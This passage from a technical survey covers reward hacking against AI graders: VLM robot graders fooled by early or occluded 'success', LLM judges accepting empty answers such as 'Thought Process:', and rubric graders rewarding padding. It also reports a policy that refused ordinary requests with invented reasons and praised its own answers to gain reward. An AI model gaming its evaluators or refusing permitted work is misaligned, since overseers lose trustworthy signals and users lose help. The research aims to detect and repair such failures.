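In separate simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found that policies trained much faster with learned progress scores than with a learned verdict of success or failure. Partial credit helps a policy that rarely succeeds, but it also rewards getting close, so a policy may learn to stop short of finishing the task.

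### Rising reward without success

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated robot had to pick up a nut and fit it in place. The open model Qwen3-VL watched each attempt and supplied the reward. Over five training runs, the average reward climbed while true success stayed at zero. The grader tended to mark attempts as successful too early, often while the robot was still picking up the nut, so the robot could collect the reward without assembling anything.

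Their repair, Demo2Reward, leaves the grader unchanged and rewrites its instruction. It starts from a few successful demonstrations, three in the simulated tasks, with a label for every frame that marks whether the task is complete. It cuts each demonstration at every frame, which produces many clips that end too early and some that end after success. A second VLM looks at the grader's mistakes and proposes new wording, and the method keeps the new wording if it raises this score:

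share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

In a task where the robot moves a can, the original wording accepted all of the finished clips and 26.1% of the unfinished ones. The best new wording accepted no unfinished clips, but only 68.8% of the finished ones. The formula gives the original wording 0.749 and the new wording 1.007. A grader that rejected everything would score 1.000, almost as much as the new wording. Gumbsch and colleagues run the search ten times from different starting points because a search that finds an instruction to reject everything rarely moves on to a different one.

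The stricter instructions produced better policies. When a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot, it succeeded as often with them as with a hand-built success check, and after about 100 attempts its success rate was 20% higher than with the original wording. Some of the instructions are odd, though. One describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the model perceives it that way, and wording like that could stop working when the lighting changes.

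The test clips all come from successful demonstrations, so they show the task before it is finished but never show the can being dropped or put in the wrong place. A policy in training will make both mistakes many times. The error rates for the new wording also come from the same clips that the search used to choose it, so they are probably too low.

The same study used the fine-tuned RoboReward model as the reward in four simulated tasks, and no policy trained with it solved any of them. The model was trained on real robot videos, so doing well on those did not guarantee that it would do well on simulated scenes.

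### SOLE-R1

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a VLM could supply the only reward for a robot learning from scratch. Their grader, also called SOLE-R1, takes the instruction, the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous progress estimate. At each step it writes a short explanation of what has changed and then a progress number between −100 and 100. The robot's reward is that number, scaled and kept within fixed limits.

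The grader learned from about 1.2 million such explanations, based on 41,000 videos. To show it failures, the researchers interrupted expert demonstrations in a simulator with random actions, after which either the robot recovered or the recording ended. Because a simulator records where everything is, a program could calculate the true progress from the distances between the gripper and the object and between the object and its goal. Real videos lack those positions, so the researchers measured progress by the fraction of the demonstration that had passed, and played stretches backwards to show progress being lost. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded the grader for estimating progress close to the true value.

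The test covered 40 tasks, such as opening windows, turning faucets and lifting cans, in four simulators and on a real tabletop. Each robot began with random movements and received no demonstrations and no reward except the grader's. With SOLE-R1 as the grader, robots reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Specialised graders that give a score without written reasoning produced almost no success, except on a few tasks in one simulator. The simulated results average three runs per task, but the real-world ones come from a single run. The general-purpose models date from 2025 and used the same fixed prompt throughout, so the gap may be smaller with current models.

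For anyone building a grader, the most useful part of the study is a plot of perceived success against true success. Each task's horizontal position is the highest progress the grader reported, averaged over attempts, and its vertical position is the highest true reward the robot achieved. Tasks where both are high have gone well. Tasks at the lower right, where the grader reported great progress but the robot achieved little, are cases of reward hacking. For tasks at the lower left, the grader correctly gave low scores, but those scores gave the robot too little guidance to improve.

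When GPT-5 or Gemini failed as a grader, the reward was usually high even though the success rate was low (lower right). When SOLE-R1 failed, both were mostly low (lower left). A developer can spot a low-reward failure from the reward alone, because it stays flat, but a high-reward failure looks like successful training.

The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure one main error. They name three errors that recur in every model: missing a brief event such as a latch releasing, misjudging an object in a partly blocked view, and giving credit because things are close together or lined up. In their full count, the largest category for all three general-purpose models is a different error, reporting a success that never happened.

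| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Unclear object state in a partial view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Credit for closeness or alignment | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that never happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

In one form of imagined success, the gripper hides an object from the camera and the grader counts it as lifted. People made a very similar mistake with OpenAI's grasping robot in 2017. SOLE-R1's most common errors are the opposite. It tends to withhold credit when it misses a latch releasing or can't tell whether a part is fully inserted.

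To find out why, Schroeder and colleagues retrained the grader with parts of its training removed. Without the written explanations, its scores became flatter and noisier, and more tasks failed for lack of guidance. When they removed the genuine failures and trained it on expert videos alone, reward hacking increased substantially. Robots learned to hover near the target, line up with it or block the camera's view of the failure.

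The expert-only grader had still trained on videos with reversed stretches, so it had seen progress being lost. But a reversed demonstration shows an object going back the way it came. It never shows a gripper closing on empty air. Taken with the RoboReward result, this is fairly strong evidence that a visual grader needs many examples of failure, and that some of them should come from robots that actually went wrong. (Removing general training in spatial reasoning also increased hacking, so failures aren't the only thing that helps.)

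### Stricter thresholds

Retraining a grader takes a lot of data. An easier option is to require more confidence before accepting an attempt. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLAW* with a VLM that answers whether a robot completed its task. They accepted an attempt only if the VLM assigned the word "yes" a probability above 0.8, rather than whenever it answered yes.

They compared the two methods on 40 hand-labelled attempts. With plain yes-or-no answers, the grader accepted 15 of 22 real successes and 8 of 18 failures, so about a third of the attempts it accepted were failures. The 0.8 threshold considerably reduced false positives. It can't recover the 7 successes that the grader missed, and a stricter rule will normally miss some more.

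Forty attempts are too few to measure an error rate well. With 8 false positives among 18 failures, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 66%. Even if a threshold let none of the 18 through, its true rate could still be as high as about 15%.

Guo and colleagues used a second model to generate 500 imagined robot videos per task, then trained the policy to imitate the ones the grader accepted, along with real successes. Rejecting a good imagined video does little harm in this system because it only wastes some computing time, while accepting a bad one trains the policy to imitate a failure. The robot's average success rate rose from 46% to 87% over two rounds, compared with 75% when it imitated only real successes. The researchers did not vary the grader's threshold in their training experiments, so the results don't show how much of that gain came from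 it. Rejecting a success would do much more harm to a robot that learns from scratch and succeeds only once in a hundred attempts.

### Accuracy in late 2026

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes an open grader from October 2026 and compares it with recent commercial models. RoboJev takes the instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera, and outputs the probability that the robot succeeded. On new recordings of a robot that was in its training data, it reached 95.2% balanced accuracy (the average of the share of successes it accepts and the share of failures it rejects) and an AUROC of 0.993.

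On 459 recordings from laboratories and robots that were not in the robot-specific training data, balanced accuracy fell to 78.2% and AUROC to 0.890. Chen's starting model, without any robot training, did slightly better, with 79.4% and 0.900. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored between 74% and 79%, but they received only four frames, which may have lowered their scores.

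If a grader made both kinds of error 22% of the time and one attempt in ten succeeded, only 28% of the attempts it accepted would be real successes. RoboJev's mix of errors is probably a little safer than that, because it tends to underestimate the chance of success on unfamiliar robots. Its probabilities are also much less reliable there, with the average gap between predicted and actual success rates growing from 3 percentage points on the familiar robot to 15 on the others. A threshold of 0.8 that works well on one robot may therefore be far too strict or too lenient on the next, so a developer has to choose it again using labelled attempts from the new setting.

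More frames seem to help, since RoboJev's AUROC on unfamiliar robots dropped to 0.776 when it was given only the final frame from each camera. But some videos don't show whether the robot succeeded. A person who labelled 200 clips that hobbyists and researchers had shared online found 65 too unclear to call a success or a failure, and Chen left these out of the accuracy figures. A robot that learns from a grader's score can produce more unclear clips if the grader passes them. RoboJev's results all come from finished recordings, and Chen has not yet measured what happens when a policy trains on its scores.

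## Grading text with a language model

A program that compares answers using fixed rules often rejects correct ones because they're written in a different form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three such programs on mathematical problems. Almost everything the programs accepted was correct, but they rejected about 14% of the correct answers. Fixed rules can easily fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". A language model usually treats the two as equivalent, so many developers use one as the grader and call it a judge.

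A language-model judge tends to accept wrong answers, which is more dangerous than rejecting correct ones. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of the correct answers to a set of maths problems and accepted none of the wrong ones. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

### What the judge reads and returns

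If a question has a known answer, the judge can compare the response with it. Essays and advice usually have no reference answer, so the judge has to assess their quality directly.

| | With a reference | Without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| The judge reads | The question, the reference answer and the response | The request and one or two responses, with general criteria |
| Its task | Decide whether the final answers match | Decide how good the response is, or which of two is better |
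| It returns | YES or NO | A score, or a choice between the two |

The reference answer should make the judge's work easy. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) told their judges to compare only the final answers, ignore differences in formatting, and output NO if the solution was "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous".

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used judges without a reference, which scored responses from 0 to 9. Their reward was the average of the possible scores x, weighted by the probability p(x) that the judge gave each one:

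reward = Σ x · p(x)

If a judge puts a probability of 0.7 on a score of 7 and 0.3 on a score of 8, the reward is the weighted average, 7.3. This lets training distinguish between two responses that would both have received a 7.

Without a reference answer, the judge has to find the mistakes itself. Gupta and Joshi report that one such judge rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% when they came from stronger models. A policy that improves during training may likewise produce wrong answers that its judge is less able to catch.

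### Empty answers that pass

Zhao and colleagues discovered a more basic problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. They then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. About 94% of its responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:", and the rest were similar openings without a solution. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct. The run's small KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse.

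The researchers then tested ten responses without content on a range of judges: a blank space, three punctuation marks, two openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the word "Solution" in four languages. The questions came from five datasets: GSM8K (school maths), MATH (competition maths), AIME (a harder competition), and two that cover many subjects. Every judge had the reference answer. The table shows how often the judges output YES, averaged over the ten responses, and the highest rate for any one response on any one dataset.

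| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | All five datasets | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
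| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 80.6% | 95.1% |

A developer who tests the judge only on ordinary responses could easily miss this, because those responses nearly always contain an answer. On 500 of them, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human annotators almost as well as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 compared with 0.90. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, corrected for chance, and has a maximum of 1.

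Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution. Suppose the question asks for 5% of 120,000 and the reference is 6,000. The judge calculates 6,000, which matches the reference, and outputs YES, even though the response was only a colon. The researchers had occasionally seen Claude Sonnet 4 solve the question itself.

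They tested the idea by removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. But on NaturalReasoning, one of the mixed collections, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The explanation also fits Llama 3 8B poorly, since that model passed 82% of the empty answers on AIME, where it could probably solve few of the problems. The explanation may hold for only some judges.

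For maths, not showing the judge the question is still an easy and effective control. In other subjects, the judge may need the question to tell whether two differently worded answers are equivalent.

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts was much less reliable. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

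### Training a judge on empty answers

Zhao and colleagues' fix is a judge called Master-RM. They started with an existing set of 160,000 graded responses. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled it NO, because even a reasonable first step isn't an answer. For example, the first sentence of one solution for finding an insurance premium included "we start by identifying the insured amount".

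Master-RM has two fine-tuned versions, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. On the ten empty responses, the smaller version's false-positive rate averaged 0.1% and the larger version's averaged 0.8%. The smaller version's verdicts on ordinary responses had a kappa of 0.91 with GPT-4o's and 0.90 with people's, so its low false-positive rate did not come from rejecting everything. The larger version agreed slightly less, at 0.89 and 0.87.

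Most of the drop in false positives seems to come from the ordinary examples. Another judge, trained on the original 160,000 responses without the truncated answers, had an average false-positive rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the truncated answers mainly lowered the highest rate, from 11.5% to 2.9% and 5.4% in the two versions.

None of the ten test responses was in Master-RM's training data, although the two openings closely resemble the truncated sentences. Gupta and Joshi also point out that the repair has been tested only on fixed responses, not against a policy that searches for new weaknesses.

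### Whether the repairs hold

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) applied the Master-RM recipe to a different judge, which still had a false-positive rate of 15.0% on cases held out of its training. Their own recipe, which uses misleading text found by an automatic search, lowered the rate to 10.0%.

They also tested their repair during training, which is stronger evidence. With the original judge, 5 of 10 runs on MATH and 3 of 10 on GSM8K collapsed into false positives, while none did with the repaired judge. But Gupta and Joshi report that a new search found text that repaired judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The repair worked in those training runs, but it might fail in a longer run or with a more capable policy.

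Fine-tuning a judge only for accuracy can make it easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge that writes out its reasoning, and it became better at recognising correct answers. But about 450 steps into training a policy with this judge, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy fell. The policy had learned to output single symbols or gibberish. This did not happen with xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict without writing any reasoning, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading response more chances to influence the verdict.

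Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4% of responses made of empty symbols, a result that looks very different from Zhao and colleagues'. The prompts may explain much of the gap, since Huang and colleagues mention adding the question to the prompt only for judges trained to check answers. In any case, a false-positive rate applies only to a judge with a particular prompt, so a developer who changes the prompt has to measure the rate again.

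Another repair is to have the judge copy the final answer out of the response and have a program compare it with the reference. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested the judge without the program. The judge was still right on 95.3% of regular responses, about the same as with the program, but its false-positive rate on responses with no final answer rose to 15.1%. The study also suggests hiding the reference from the judge while it copies the answer, because otherwise it may copy from the reference instead of the response.

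This is close to requiring quoted evidence. A program could also check that the copied words occur in the response, which would catch an invented answer. The program couldn't tell whether a genuine quotation supports the verdict, so the method is most useful for questions with short answers.

### Confidence and self-praise

Some responses gain credit by claiming to be right. Huang and colleagues gave judges wrong answers with openings in which, for example, the writer says it is an AI assistant and knows the answer is correct. Their fine-tuned judge accepted 35.0% of these, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.3%, and the 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify accepted 0.2%. These rates don't isolate the effect of confidence, because a lenient judge might have accepted some of the answers without the openings.

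A policy can learn to use such claims, as Liu and colleagues found when they trained policies with judges that had no reference. They treated a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges, which supplied the reward, and also used it to evaluate the finished policies.

When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, the policies eventually earned nearly the maximum reward while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed this, but neither size nor a KL penalty prevented it. xVerify also skips the reasoning and performed well, but it had a reference answer to compare with. Policies trained with reasoning judges seemed to do much better, since gpt-oss-120b gave them high scores too.

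When the researchers read the responses, they found that one of the best-scoring policies declined ordinary requests, invented reasons for declining, and praised its own answers. This policy, a small Llama model, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 with 85.2%. gpt-oss-120b still didn't detect the trick after the researchers added rules against it to the model's instructions. A stronger judge is therefore a poor check on a weaker one if the same responses fool both.

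Using several judges may not help much either. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes.

### Length and formatting

Judges can also prefer a response for its appearance. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this with pairs of responses that had essentially the same content. In some pairs, one response was padded to nearly three times the length. In others, one used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. The table shows the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted response, minus the share in which it chose the other, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

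| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

On 30 of the pairs, every judge except GPT-4o chose the markdown version at least 73% of the time. Some preference for markdown might be reasonable, since it can make a response easier to read, but two people chose it only 57% of the time on average on the same pairs. The preference for length is less uniform, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter responses. All five judges could usually tell when length was useful, choosing a complete answer over a cut-off version of it in 88% to 100% of cases.

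Earlier studies found that judges often favoured a response because of its position in the prompt. This bias has largely disappeared, at least for these judges. When the two responses were identical, their preference for either position was no more than 0.04.

The usual control for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the responses reversed, and call the result a tie if the verdicts disagree. This still has some value, because verdicts on difficult pairs can change. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2% on MT-Bench, a set of everyday requests. But on LLMBar, where one response is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%, since many of the new ties replaced correct verdicts. Swapping also does little to correct formatting bias, because a judge that favors markdown will favor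 it in either position.

Step-by-step reasoning works better against formatting bias. It reduced the preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, though most of the preference remained. It also raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. Soumik recommends the more direct solution of giving all responses the same formatting before grading, but did not test it.

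None of the controls Soumik tested reduced the preference for length in every judge. Benchmark developers sometimes correct for length afterwards by estimating how much it affects the judge's choices and calculating what the result would be for responses of equal length. Arena-Hard has a similar correction for both length and formatting, but it did little to lower the scores of Liu and colleagues' policies. A version trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses scored above 95% without the correction and still scored 90.8% on creative writing with it. The correction can't remove the effect of self-praise because it measures only the effects of length and formatting.

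Most of these judges date from 2024 or 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may well make fewer of these mistakes. But good results on the ten empty responses are weak evidence that a new judge is reliable, because its developer may have trained it on them.

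## Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one task, and a grader marks each criterion as met or not met. Developers use rubrics to train models on open-ended requests that have no reference answer, such as medical questions. They ask a language-model judge a series of narrow questions, such as whether the answer tells the patient when to see a doctor, instead of asking how good the answer is. A program then combines the verdicts into a reward.

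Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

The rubric gives faults negative weights, but the formula ignores the minus sign. Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever, and the answer names a suitable drug but gives no dose, says when to see a doctor, and doesn't recommend antibiotics.

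| Criterion | Weight | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a suitable drug and gives its dose | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recommends antibiotics without a reason | −2 | 2 (avoided) | 2 (avoided) |
| Reward | | 5/10 = 0.5 | 10/10 = 1.0 |

The lenient grader scores this answer as high as one that also gives the correct dose, so training does not push the policy to learn doses.

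A blank answer would earn 0.2, because it avoids the fault. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different formula, which subtracts the weight of any faults and divides by the positive weights only. Under that formula, the blank answer gets 0 and the fever answer gets 3/8, or 0.375, from the strict grader. The choice of formula often makes no difference to training. The studies below mostly use GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt and measures how many standard deviations each one scores above or below their average. One formula is a stretched and shifted version of the other, so these distances are the same unless the developer sets negative scores to zero. The choice does matter when people compare published scores. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria, the same untrained model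 scored 0.21 under the paper's formula and 0.47 under the one above.

### Credit that stronger graders reject

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% in both subjects.

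To find out what training was teaching the policy, the researchers checked it every 25 steps and looked at new credits, meaning criteria that the training grader now marked as met but had not at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

If the new credits are worth 200 points and the whole panel rejects 78 points' worth, the rate is 39%. A credit that only two panel members reject doesn't count as rejected, so the researchers treat the rate as a lower bound.

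| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the weak grader's medical run, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of what the policy had newly gained credit for. A rising rate doesn't prove that the policy is getting worse, because real improvements may simply run out and leave mostly errors among the new credits. But the panel's own score for this policy slipped from a peak of 0.38 to 0.36 while the training reward kept climbing, and its HealthBench score also fell back. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise in exploitation, so the small size of the first model isn't the explanation. (The study also proposes a warning sign that needs no panel, the self-internalisation gap, which uses the policy's own probabilities.)

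On answers that medical and science experts had graded, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, which measures how well a grader identifies both passes and failures. The strong training grader scored 80 and the weak one about 75. So when the panel overrules the strong grader, the panel isn't clearly right, which makes the strong grader's exploitation rates less certain than the weak grader's.

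A developer may not need an expensive grader. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models with a range of graders on medical, legal and financial rubrics. On one set of medical tasks, a policy trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46 and one trained with the open model Gemma 4 26B scored 0.45. Gemma cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the study's reference judges. A grader's agreement with the reference judges didn't reliably predict how well its policy would score. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more than Grok did, but its policy scored only 0.37. Very weak graders could do harm, and one left the smallest policy well below its untrained score. Plesner and colleagues didn't run a dedicated test for reward hacking, and they scored the finished policies against the same kind of rubric used in training,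 which can't reveal damage that the rubric doesn't mention.

### Three common grading errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the panel had unanimously rejected and asked GPT-5.4 to explain in one sentence why the training grader had made each mistake. The explanations fell into three groups. In this table, the answers and the first two criteria are invented, and the third criterion is adapted from the study's dataset.

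| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Names the drug and gives its dose | "Give her paracetamol." |
| Treating something unstated as if it were stated | 34.6% | Explains why children should not take aspirin | "Don't give her aspirin." |
| Accepting a related claim in place of the exact one | 29.4% | States that in pregnancy, plasma volume rises more than red cell mass | "Pregnancy affects the blood." |

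In the aspirin case, a judge may fill in the missing reason from its own knowledge of Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous complication. Similarly, some judges seem to solve a mathematics problem themselves and then give credit to an empty answer.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Better instructions may not help much, because the grading prompt already required an answer to meet every part of a criterion to get credit. It made an exception for lists that begin with "such as", "for example" or "including", where a single item was enough. Under a prompt like this, a rubric author who wants every item should avoid those words.

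Another option is to split compound criteria, as *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instructs its rubric-writing model to do. In the fever rubric, the drug and the dose could be worth 2.5 points each, so the grader would no longer have to notice that half of a requirement is missing. But even a strict grader would now give the answer 0.75 instead of 0.5, which is too generous if a drug name is useless without a dose. In that case, the developer could have the grader check the drug and the dose separately, and have a program award the 5 points only if both checks pass.

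### When the rubric leaves something out

A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the original model with the medical policy that the strong grader had trained. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Without the rubrics, they also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7:

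| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Some of the disagreement arose because the judges without rubrics had instructions to mark down padding and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The rubrics mostly lacked these standards. A patient would still care about the fall in factual correctness, whatever they thought about length.

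The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward adding things. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a list of three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding something, such as false statements or invented details. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should contain, but they can't easily list every way an answer might mislead.

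During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can meet many of the disclaimer criteria by adding the same sentence to every answer. As the policy met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answers to that prompt tended to get longer and contain more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed, so the policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

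These correlations don't prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown, and their reference judges may share blind spots with the training graders. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by planting known biases in a judge.

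### Easy criteria that make up for a missing one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to how the criteria are added up. In a weighted sum, a policy can miss the most important criterion and make up the points with easy ones. One policy trained this way answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters. The answer failed both physician-written criteria for the case, one of which prohibits burying the referral to a doctor in a long text.

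The researchers found signs of the problem before any training, when they edited a model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording changed it. Any developer could run this test on a new rubric with little effort.

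Next, they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with the same medical criteria but different ways of combining them. In one version, they sorted the criteria into a few groups, and a group earned its combined weight only if the answer met all of its criteria:

reward = weight of groups whose criteria all hold / total weight

When a policy earns a group's weight only by meeting every criterion in the group, meeting an easy criterion adds little reward unless the policy is also likely to meet the others. If a group has one easy criterion and two hard ones, and the policy meets each hard one 20% of the time, independently, then meeting the easy one earns the group's weight only 4% of the time.

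ProRubric, the method the study recommends, also rewrites each group as a single description. It adds a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. In the editing test, recommending a needless high-risk procedure lowered the score by 5.8 points under ProRubric and did not lower it under the weighted sum.

The table shows two scores for each trained model. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, which uses detailed criteria much like those in training. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

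| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

These results are better evidence about causes than a correlation, because the criteria stay the same in most rows. Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, while changing how the criteria combine recovered 9 to 11 points. But even ProRubric, which combines grouping with rewriting, recovered less than 40% of the lost appropriateness. The group scores are still added together, so the policy can make up for failing one group by satisfying another. In science, regrouping the original criteria and rewriting them one by one each recovered at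 most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

ProRubric also has a weakness that the study doesn't test. Its judge gives one verdict for each group, so it has to notice when a single part is missing, and graders often fail to do this with compound criteria. Judging each part separately and having a program combine the verdicts would avoid the problem.

A model trained to imitate the example answers in the same dataset scored 66.3 for appropriateness, higher than the untrained model, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric's stayed almost the same. A developer who has good example answers should try imitation before building a rubric reward.

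### Changing the rubric before or during training

Three other repairs change the criteria used to score the policy. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly leaves some criteria out of the reward at each training step. Rezaei and colleagues write new criteria as training goes on, and Zhang and colleagues add criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones. The studies use different models and measures, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

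| Repair | Measure | Ordinary rubric | Repaired rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping about half the criteria | Difficult HealthBench prompts | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| | ResearchQA (science) | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Adding criteria during training | AlpacaEval (general requests) | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.0% | 30.4% |
| | Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 52.4% | 56.5% |
| | GPQA (science questions) | 36.2% | 38.1% |
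| Separating the best answers | Win rate on health prompts | 21.7% | 34.4% |
| | HealthBench | 30.0% | 35.1% |

Rubric Dropout scores all answers to the same prompt on the same random selection of criteria at a given step, because otherwise their scores would not be comparable. Suppose two answers each score 4 points above average, one from a single 4-point criterion and the other from four 1-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of staying in, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 0 or 4 points, while the second's is between 1 and 3 about 88% of the time. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore earns a less dependable reward. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, and their experiments don't establish that it explains the results.

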